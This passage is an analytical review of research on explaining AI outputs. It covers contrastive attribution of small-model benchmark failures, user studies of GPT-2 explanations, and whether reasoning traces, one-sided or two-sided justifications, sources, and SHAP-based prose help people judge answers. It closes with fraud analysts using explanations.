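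### Which failures contrastive attribution explained

Contrastive attribution is best supported as a way to analyze errors that someone has already found. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to failures on four widely used benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (multi-step tasks with software tools), MATH (mathematics) and EvalPlus (programming). The failures came from Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

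Before explaining a failure, Tan and colleagues had to find the first wrong token and a better one to compare it with. They used four strong language models, including GPT-5.2, to locate candidates for the wrong token, which people then checked. They looked for the better token among the failing model's ten most probable tokens, then among a larger model's, and finally tried to supply one by hand. They accepted a token only if substituting it for the wrong one led to a correct result. They also required that the failing model had given the wrong token a clearly higher probability than the better one.

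| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair of tokens | Share with no valid better token |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

(Other failures dropped out for other reasons. On EvalPlus, the most common one was that the researchers could not identify the first wrong token.)

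These figures suggest that model-supplied alternatives may not be enough. Even with the correct result to aim for and three places to look, the researchers often found no single token that would have fixed the output. Their standard was strict, and a less exact alternative might still give a useful explanation. When they tried three other alternatives in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten most influential input tokens stayed the same. But many failures build up over several steps, and comparing two tokens can't capture those.

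Input highlights were enough to explain most of the failures that passed the filter on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. In one, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smaller model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. Tan and colleagues compared the comma with "and", and found that the word "commas" in the instruction had not pushed the smaller model away from the comma, as it had the 4-billion-parameter model. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. A programming failure had the opposite fault. The model began a range of numbers at "a" instead of at the smaller of two inputs, and the highlights showed that it had relied heavily on an irrelevant "(a" earlier in the prompt.

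The researchers could not explain many of the failures on MATH, even after tracing the scores through the model's layers. In one, the model had correctly calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, but then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. No word in the prompt causes an arithmetic error like that, so an explanation would have to follow the model's internal calculation in much finer detail.

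Whether a heatmap "explains" a failure is partly a matter of opinion. Two annotators who classified the cases independently agreed at first on 47% to 71% of them, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of a set of programming cases. A more objective test is to mask the highest-scoring input tokens. In all 60 failures tested, masking an average of only 1.7 tokens stopped the model from preferring the wrong token, so the highlighted words did influence the error, though the model's new choice was not necessarily correct.

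This could save a practitioner time when revising a prompt if they already have a list of failures, but it would not have produced that list. The benchmarks' own checks identified the failures, and the search for better tokens required knowing what a correct result looked like.

### The user study with GPT-2

Yin and Neubig had also tested their explanations on people, but with a different question. They showed ten graduate students in machine learning the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "herself" and "themselves". The students had to pick the word that GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted, then say whether the explanation had been useful.

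The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words. Each student worked on ten pairs, with 40 sentences per pair, which gave 4,000 answers across all students. For each pair, a student saw either no explanation or one of four kinds, chosen at random. GPT-2 was right in half of the examples, so a student who always chose the correct word would have scored 50%.

| Explanation | Predicted GPT-2's word | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
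|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions beat the ordinary ones by 1.6 and 1.5 percentage points overall. Yin and Neubig report that both differences were statistically significant after allowing for variation between students and word pairs, but the differences are small and come from only ten people, so they deserve caution. The students rated contrastive erasure useful 18 points more often than ordinary erasure, although it improved their predictions only slightly.

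The table is most informative where it separates GPT-2's correct outputs from its errors. When GPT-2 was right, the students could often predict its output by choosing the word that fitted the sentence. When it was wrong, they had to predict a mistake, and even with contrastive explanations they did little better than chance.

All of these figures measure simulatability. The students never had to say whether GPT-2's word was correct.

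### Contrasting the AI's choice with the person's

A foil can also come from predicting what the user would have answered. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs and goals, and found that the foil had to match the user's expectation for an explanation to work well. Contrastive explanations also made people more confident that the system was behaving correctly, which is an improvement only when the system deserves that confidence.

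*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) also measured people's decisions. Its 628 online participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. A simulated AI gave the best answer in 71.4% of cases. For Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, it recommended pilates. The contrastive explanation said that many people would choose resistance training, which builds muscle but does less for flexibility. The researchers predicted this popular choice from other people's earlier answers. GPT-4 worded the explanations but did not choose the exercises.

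Another group saw a conventional explanation, which listed the reasons for pilates without mentioning an alternative. A third group had no AI help. All participants did five tasks without help before the main part of the experiment and five more afterwards.

| Measure | Contrastive explanation | Conventional explanation | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the main part | 56% | 58% | 31% |
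| Wrong AI advice followed | 58% | 58% | – |
| Correct choices afterwards, without help | 47% | 39% | 32% |

Participants who saw contrastive explanations learned significantly more about choosing exercises, but they were no better at spotting bad advice. Two other groups also followed wrong advice about as often as the group with conventional explanations. One saw randomly chosen foils, and the other answered first and then saw their own choice as the foil.

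Buçinca and colleagues did not report how often participants accepted correct advice, but their averages allow a rough estimate. When the AI was right, participants could be right only by agreeing with it. Participants with AI help chose correctly 56% of the time overall and 14% of the time when the AI was wrong, so they accepted about 73% of the correct advice. They also accepted 58% of the wrong advice, only around 15 points less. On the cases where the AI was wrong, participants without any help chose correctly 29% of the time, about twice as often as those with AI help.

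The experiment's design made errors particularly hard to catch. Whenever the AI was wrong, it recommended the most popular wrong answer, and the explanation compared this with the second most popular wrong answer. Even a participant who considered both options carefully would not have seen the right one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this as a reason the contrast did not reduce reliance on bad advice. A better foil might have reduced it, but a system that could reliably offer the right answer as the foil whenever its recommendation was wrong could have recommended that answer instead.

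## Written justifications: persuasion, and arguments on both sides

A written justification can give a reader facts and arguments to check, unlike highlighted words or lists of alternatives. If the abstract labeller answers "yes" and adds that the researchers assigned 204 patients at random to a drug or a placebo, the data scientist can look for that statement in the abstract. But a language model can write an equally fluent justification for a wrong label.

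### How models produce justifications

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. Traces can be long and repetitive, and users of the leading closed models rarely see them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead, which a second model can write from the trace (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

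Post-hoc justifications come from a separate request made after a model has answered. The same model, or a different one, receives the question, the answer, and an instruction to explain why the answer is correct, without first being asked whether it is.

Software can also turn attribution scores into prose. One method in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) inserted a passage's highest-scoring sentences into a template that began "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Another had GPT-4o mini rewrite the top-scoring evidence as one fluent sentence without adding anything.

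None of these texts is guaranteed to describe how the model reached its answer. A reasoning trace can influence the answer, because the model computes the answer from all the text so far, but the trace may leave out what mattered most. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) cites experiments in which models' written reasoning omitted a factor that had biased their answers. Palod and colleagues cite others in which traces helped models reach correct answers even though the text made no sense to a reader. A summary can lose or distort parts of the trace. Reasons written afterwards can't have contributed to the answer, and if another model wrote them, that model had no access to the original computation. A prose version of attribution scores can't be more faithful than the scores themselves.

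A justification can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's computation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, define an explanation as the reasons why an answer is correct, not why the model gave it. A valid proof establishes a theorem however the model found it. But an explanation that accurately describes the model's faulty reasoning can still persuade a reader who doesn't notice the fault. When someone is judging a single output, being able to check the reasons matters most.

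### Judging answers to problems too hard to solve

Palod and colleagues tested justifications on people who would struggle to check them. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, had answered four of the eight wrongly. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and were paid $3 plus 25 cents for every right judgement.

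The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the problem and R1's answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini instead. The other two groups read justifications written by a different model, DeepSeek V3. One of them read an argument that the answer was correct, whether or not it was, and the other read arguments for and against the answer. Each argument was up to 250 words long.

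| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Judged rightly | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

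(The figures for judging accuracy are from the paper's appendix and match the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different ones for four of the groups, including 60.4% for full traces, an exact tie with arguments on both sides.)

Because half of the answers were wrong, apart from random variation, differences in how accurately people judged the answers here reflect how well they told right ones from wrong ones.

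Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers regardless of correctness, and that only arguments on both sides help people distinguish right from wrong. Their figures only partly support this. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those shown a one-sided argument accepted more correct and more incorrect answers. But those shown the full trace accepted many more correct answers and about as many incorrect ones (54.0%, compared with 54.2% for the answer alone). The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers was 21.0 points with traces, 20.8 with arguments on both sides and 6.3 with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided group accepted more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones than the answer-only group, but the group shown summaries did so too.

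Their claim about "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, has a similar problem. They write in the introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it compared with no explanation, but the group shown only the answer had the highest rate, 47.3%. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, but it would mean that the justifications helped participants somewhat.

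Arguments on both sides had the lowest rate of false acceptance, 46.9%. This would matter to a practitioner for whom a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary check. Someone who wanted to keep as many correct answers as possible would do better with the full trace.

#### How much of this could be chance

The percentages imply 192 judgements each in the answer-only and two-sided groups, as if 24 people had taken part rather than 25, and 200 in each of the others. For two groups with judging accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and *n*₁ and *n*₂ judgements, the standard error of the difference is

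√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

The figure was 60.4% with arguments on both sides and 53.1% with the answer alone, based on 192 judgements each. The standard error of this 7.3-point difference is about 5 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points in each direction. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of 17 points. The appendix gives nearly the same interval, from −2.6 to 17.0. A study would need about 720 judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, and it might need more because one person's eight judgements tend to resemble each other.

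The appendix also reports regressions that account for differences between people and between problems. In these, people who read arguments on both sides judged significantly more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). They also accepted significantly fewer incorrect answers than people who read only the argument in favour (p = 0.017). Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who read full traces (p = 0.933).

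These results call for caution. They are the only two significant ones among twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The accuracy regression also gives a surprisingly narrow interval. It estimates that the odds of a right judgement with the answer alone are 0.72 times the odds with two-sided arguments, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.97. A direct calculation from the counts gives 0.74, with an interval of 0.50 to 1.11, and allowing for repeated judgements by the same people should normally widen an interval. All the regressions compare the other groups with the two-sided group, so none of them tests whether the other justifications were better or worse than no justification.

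Even if the differences are real, they would be of limited use with a more accurate model. Suppose the publisher's labeller is right on 95% of 20,000 abstracts, and someone checks its labels with the same acceptance rates as Palod and colleagues' participants. With arguments on both sides, the checker would reject 531 of the 1,000 wrong labels but also 6,137 of the 19,000 right ones, so about 8% of the rejected labels would be wrong. The figure would be 9% with full traces, 6% with the answer alone, and 5% if the checker rejected labels at random.

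#### What an argument against the answer contains

One of the problems was to evaluate an integral, which R1 did correctly. The argument in favour gave the worked solution. R1 had made no mistakes, so the argument against listed only mistakes that someone could make, such as misusing a symmetry rule or getting −1 instead of 1 for one part of the calculation.

When an answer is wrong, an argument against it can point to a real error. Readers who can tell real errors from merely possible ones could learn a lot from comparing the arguments, but for other readers the objections would cast doubt on every answer. This may explain why two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers in particular, but Palod and colleagues did not test whether DeepSeek V3's objections to wrong answers were better than its objections to right ones. An argument against an answer doesn't need to name an alternative,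 as a contrastive explanation does, so it can be useful even when nobody has thought of the right answer.

Participants also said whether they could have solved each problem. When they said they could not, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with full traces, 57.0% with summaries, 56.7% with arguments on both sides, 51.2% with the argument in favour and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were most accurate without any justification, at 80.0%. These figures are even less certain than those for the full groups because the subgroups are smaller.

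### Sources and contradictions

Researchers had warned about persuasive explanations well before reasoning traces became common. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowd workers check factual claims using a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. The workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. The experiment was small, with 16 people in each condition, and the models it used are now old, but Palod and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their two-sided arguments.

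Kim, who also led the experiment on hedges, studied explanations and sources on a larger scale. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each participant saw every combination once: a correct or incorrect answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

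ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right answer to every question and another for the wrong answer. The researchers prompted it by asking why each answer was correct, and they made only small edits to the explanations. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

The table shows the acceptance rates from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, along with the judging accuracy that they imply.

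| What the response contained | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Judged rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted incorrect answers more often than correct ones when they saw the answer alone, because the wrong answer often seemed more likely. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

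Explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 11.0 points and of incorrect answers by 4.6 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance in both cases. The smaller increase, on its own, could be due to chance, but participants found the explanations for wrong answers convincing. They rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.51 out of 7 when the answer was wrong and 5.52 when it was right. Explanations also made them more confident in their own answers in both cases, and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

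Adding sources without an explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 6.2 percentage points and lowered acceptance of incorrect ones by 10.0. Sources let people check an answer without relying on the model's own account, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when the links contradicted it. But participants clicked on a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases that included links. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of incorrect answers back up, from 68.2% to 76.9%.

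Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may also have been easier in other ways.

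A contradiction is a useful warning because readers can notice it without knowing the right answer. If the labeller's answer is "yes" but the explanation is that the authors observed patients without assigning any treatment, the data scientist only needs to know what a trial is to see that something is wrong. But nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction, so a consistent explanation is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

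### Prose versions of attribution scores

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prose helps readers use attribution scores. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and no people took part. The model being explained predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays, and was not a language model. The two language models also wrote the explanations, using the predictions, the input data, the predicting model's average errors and the SHAP attribution scores.

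In the first of five experiments, the model judges estimated how far off each prediction was by choosing one of four ranges of error. They already had the SHAP scores and the average errors. They chose the right range 41.7% of the time without the prose and 39.2% with it. The second experiment added a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% without prose, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.8% with the placebo. The judges' confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 without prose to 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues infer that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. That is plausible, since the real and placebo explanations did not differ significantly, but the increase with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

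Two more experiments tested whether prose helped the judges predict how the forecast would change when the inputs changed, or learn from earlier examples. Accuracy was about four points higher with the prose in both experiments, but neither difference was significant.

The last experiment is the most relevant to a practitioner who moves a model to new data. Lukassen and colleagues made the previous weeks' electricity use unrealistically low in winter and high in summer, ran the forecasting model on these figures, and asked the judges whether each prediction was reliable. The judges flagged 30% of these predictions as unreliable without prose explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations had described the misleading inputs as if they were normal. On the original data, the judges called 95.0% of the predictions reliable without prose and 98.3% with it. The prose made them more accepting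 in both cases, but mainly where they should have been suspicious.

These results may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, explanations barely improved the volunteers' predictions of GPT-4's replies, but they improved a stronger model judge's predictions by an average of about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30. A model judge matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent prose would mislead people even more than it misled their judges, but recommend testing this.

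People seem to have trouble judging whether such prose is accurate. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues had 20 people compare a language model's explanations of predictions about credit applications and diabetes risk with fixed templates. The raters could see the information each explanation drew on. AI experts rated the language model's versions as less factually correct than the templates, while lay people rated them as more correct. Even the three most consistent raters in each group hardly agreed on factual correctness. Agreement was 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for lay people, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

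### Signs of error in the justification itself

Some evidence suggests that justifications of wrong answers differ from justifications of right ones. Patil had DeepSeek-R1 classify over 100,000 film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and give its reasons. To find the words that mattered for each classification, Patil trained simple linear classifiers, which give each word a weight for or against a label, on the same kinds of text. Patil then measured how many of the five strongest words on each side appeared in R1's explanation.

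On the news articles, R1's explanations of correct labels mentioned 54.2% of the supporting words and 15.7% of the contradicting ones, according to one type of classifier. Its explanations of incorrect labels mentioned 41.3% of the supporting words and 29.4% of the contradicting ones. The pattern was the same for the other two kinds of text and with a second type of classifier. An explanation's content therefore gives some information about whether the label is correct.

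It is less clear that a reader could use it. Patil sometimes describes the contradicting words as evidence against the label that R1 chose. If so, a careful reader might notice that an explanation undermines its own conclusion. But in the detailed description of the method, Patil measures each word against the label that the linear classifier chose. When R1 is wrong and the classifier is right, the "contradicting" words are then evidence against the true label. One would expect R1 to cite such words in support of its wrong label, so the explanation could look consistent. The measurement would mostly reflect disagreement between R1 and the classifier, which a practitioner could find more easily by comparing the two labels.

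The difference is also small for any single output. On the news articles, wrong labels had an average of 1.5 contradicting words out of five, compared with 0.8 for right ones. Training the classifier requires texts with known labels, and a data scientist who has such texts can check the model's labels against the known ones directly. Patil measured overlap between words and did not test whether human readers could spot errors.

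### Predicting the model's next answer

In their earlier study, Hong and Roth make a different argument for justifications, that they help people predict what a model will do. The volunteers' average gain was small, but it differed between types of altered question. Their predictions improved by six points when the altered question included extra facts, and by four when it replaced a key term with a related word or reversed an assumption. When a language model had written the altered question, the change was between −2 and +1 points. Each of these figures comes from only 100 questions, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

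The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question, and sometimes did worse when it contained a memorable but irrelevant detail. For example, one volunteer switched from a correct prediction about police officers to a wrong one after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, the model judges became less likely to predict that it would repeat that answer. For altered questions written by language models, the share of such predictions fell by 20 to 30 points. The explanations may have contained facts that pointed to the right answer. This pattern could bear on correctness, but the judges were predicting GPT-4's next reply rather than assessing its first one.

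In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared several kinds of justification on the same prediction task. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the judge, GPT-5 mini, predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage.

| What the judge saw | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
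| Template with the highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| GPT-4o mini's rewriting of attribution results | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Template with the highest-scoring word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent rewriting was much less useful than the plain template that quoted a whole sentence. Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful, but much of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote it. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so the judge had apparently learned more about the passage than about Llama 3.

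## Why an explanation can satisfy without revealing accuracy

The data scientists at Elsevier felt that the displays helped them understand the model but did not show how accurate it was. These opinions are compatible because an explanation gives a reason for an output, and people can find that reason clear, and even true, without learning whether the output is right. Several researchers have tried to work out what else an explanation needs to improve people's judgement.

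### When an explanation makes the answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the model's answer, meaning work out whether it is correct. The argument runs as follows:

1. To do better than either the model or the person alone, the person has to keep most of the model's right answers and replace enough of its wrong ones.
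2. That requires a way to tell which answers are right, case by case.
3. Without help, the person can be sure only by solving the problem, and then the model has saved no work.
4. A useful explanation therefore makes it cheaper to check an answer than to produce one.
5. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which rarely makes checking cheaper.

An explanation can succeed by making an answer easy to check. Suppose a model answers that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and draws the path as its explanation. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. A quoted passage can work just as well. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence about his birth in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader only has to read that sentence to check the answer.

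Highlighted words usually don't help a reader check whether a model's label is right. Suppose a model labels a film review "positive" and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader would discover the mistake only by reading the whole review, which they could have done without the model. Odd-looking highlights don't show that the label is wrong either, because a model can give the right label for a bad reason.

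An explanation can be enough to check the answer to one question but not another. Suppose a model explains its answer about a maze by drawing a path. If the path runs through a wall, a person can see that it is wrong, but can't tell whether the maze has another path. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit isn't enough, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three.

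Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but five successes are few, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. They also limit the claim to decisions about single cases. They think explanations may be more useful for debugging and auditing, which are a large part of a practitioner's work.

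Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) object in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can help even if it doesn't verify the model's answer. It might remind people of something they know that the model doesn't, or warn them that the model is unreliable. A note giving the model's overall accuracy can't confirm any single answer, but it could be more useful than a detailed explanation of each answer.

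Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlights from LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, examples of similar reviews raised it by 8, and randomly highlighted words raised it by 7. Nobody can verify an answer with random highlights, so verification can't be the only way explanations raise scores. The model was much better than people at this task, so they may have become more accurate by accepting more of its answers, right or wrong, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

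### What an explanation can add to the input

Software computes a post-hoc explanation from the input, the output and the model. Guo and colleagues use this to show that, for an ideal decision-maker, the explanation contains nothing new. This imaginary person knows how often each combination of input and output goes with each possible right answer. Since the input and output already determine the explanation, seeing it does not change what they believe:

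P(right answer | input, output, explanation) = P(right answer | input, output).

With the same beliefs, they make the same decisions and get the same score. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the output adds nothing either. The best possible score therefore depends on the input alone. Let *a* be a decision, *s* the fact it depends on, *u*(*a*, *s*) the resulting score and *X* the input. Guo and colleagues compare two ideal scores:

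*R*_X = E[ max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) | *X* ] ],

*R*_∅ = max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) ].

The first belongs to someone who sees each input and makes perfect use of it. The second belongs to someone who knows only the overall frequencies and makes the same decision every time. The upper bound on an explanation's value is the difference,

Δ = *R*_X − *R*_∅.

Someone using the abstract labeller has to decide whether to accept each label. Suppose a right verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a perfect reader could always tell from the abstract whether the label is right. If the model is 95% accurate, a person who accepts every label scores 0.95 on average, so an explanation could add at most 0.05. If the model is 60% accurate, an explanation could add up to 0.40. This limit also depends on how serious each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong label loses 10 points and rejecting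 a right one loses 1, accepting every label from the 95% accurate model loses an average of 0.5 points per label, all of which a perfect reader would avoid.

The bound has the same value for every kind of explanation. A researcher can therefore calculate it before building one, to see whether the task leaves any room for improvement. (People who do worse than *R*_∅ on their own could gain more than Δ, but then just telling them the overall frequencies would also help.)

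Real people are not ideal reasoners, which limits what the proof shows about them. For example, when software computes the route through a maze, the route gives an ideal solver no new information, but it saves everyone else a long search. Guo and colleagues accept this point and conclude that an explanation is valuable when it helps people extract what the input already contains, or combine it with what they know.

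So the gain from explanations should depend on how much people miss without them, and the re-analysis supports this. In the hotel review experiment, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, and explanations helped. Guo and colleagues also looked at the beer and book reviews that Bansal and colleagues had used, where explanations added almost nothing to what people's decisions already reflected. Accuracy there changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what they overlook.

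The argument applies less clearly to written justifications, because a language model can draw on facts from its training that the reader has never come across, such as the population of Brazil. The proof still holds for the ideal decision-maker, who by definition knows how questions relate to correct answers, but it has little bearing on a reader who lacks the fact. That reader still has to verify the fact.

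An explanation can also reveal something about accuracy if it uses correct answers. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents a version of SHAP that scores features by the information they give about the true outcome, not only about the AI's prediction. This version led to better performance than an existing explanation method. But it needs cases with known outcomes, and those cases are enough to measure the model's accuracy directly.

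### From a few outputs to an error rate

Suppose an explanation is so good that the data scientist can tell whether the label beside it is right. They still have to get from the labels they have inspected to the share of all 20,000 that are right. Reading explanations takes time, so they will inspect perhaps 20. If those are a random selection, the chance that they notice no error at all is

(1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*))^20,

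where *a* is the model's accuracy and *f* is the share of wrong labels they mistakenly accept.

| Model's accuracy | Chance of noticing no error if they catch every one | Chance if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% |
| 90% | 12% | 36% |
| 80% | 1% | 12% |

A sample of 20 outputs with no errors would therefore be unsurprising from a model with 1,000 wrong labels, and quite possible from one with 2,000. Accuracy is even harder to judge when the sample isn't random. Practitioners tend to look at outputs that users complained about or that a certainty display marked red, and these will contain more errors than the rest. A demonstration with well-chosen examples will contain fewer. Explaining each output more fully doesn't correct for a small sample or a biased selection.

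People seem to read more into explanations than they contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 online participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. Participants saw one of two simple models, a logistic regression or a decision tree, with four kinds of explanation. For each kind, they judged one statement about something the explanation showed and one about something it left open. They best understood feature importance and a picture of the model's decision boundary, but they also drew unsupported conclusions most readily from these two. Participants who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation left the matter open. Xuan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people inferred facts about a whole model from attributions for single predictions. Neither study tested judgements of accuracy, but someone making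 a similar leap would conclude from a few sensible explanations that the model is usually right.

One explanation can still tell a practitioner something about accuracy if it exposes a rule that the model applies to many cases. Suppose an attribution shows that the model relies on the word "randomisation" when it labels a paper on Mendelian randomisation. The data scientist can search the collection, find that 300 abstracts use this method and report no trial, and see that the model labelled all of them "yes". They then know that at least 1.5% of the 20,000 labels are wrong, so accuracy is at most 98.5%. They got this upper limit by counting cases whose right label they knew, and the search doesn't find errors with other causes.

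Explanations of a model's general logic may help more than explanations of single outputs. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall prediction logic delegated more often and more effectively. The explanation improved their judgement of their own ability rather than their estimate of the AI's accuracy.

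### Fraud analysts and loan decisions

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The analysts reviewed real transactions and could approve or decline each one, or escalate it to a senior colleague. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, gave each transaction a risk score.

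The researchers used 500 transactions for each of seven conditions. Three conditions showed the six most influential features according to LIME, TreeSHAP (which computes Shapley values for tree models) or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method. Two others showed random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions.

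| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time (seconds) | Share of frauds identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 48.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 29.9% |

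The risk score made the analysts almost 30 seconds faster per transaction. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their decisions, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down by about 16 and 14 seconds. Yet the analysts were more satisfied with real explanations and said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone.

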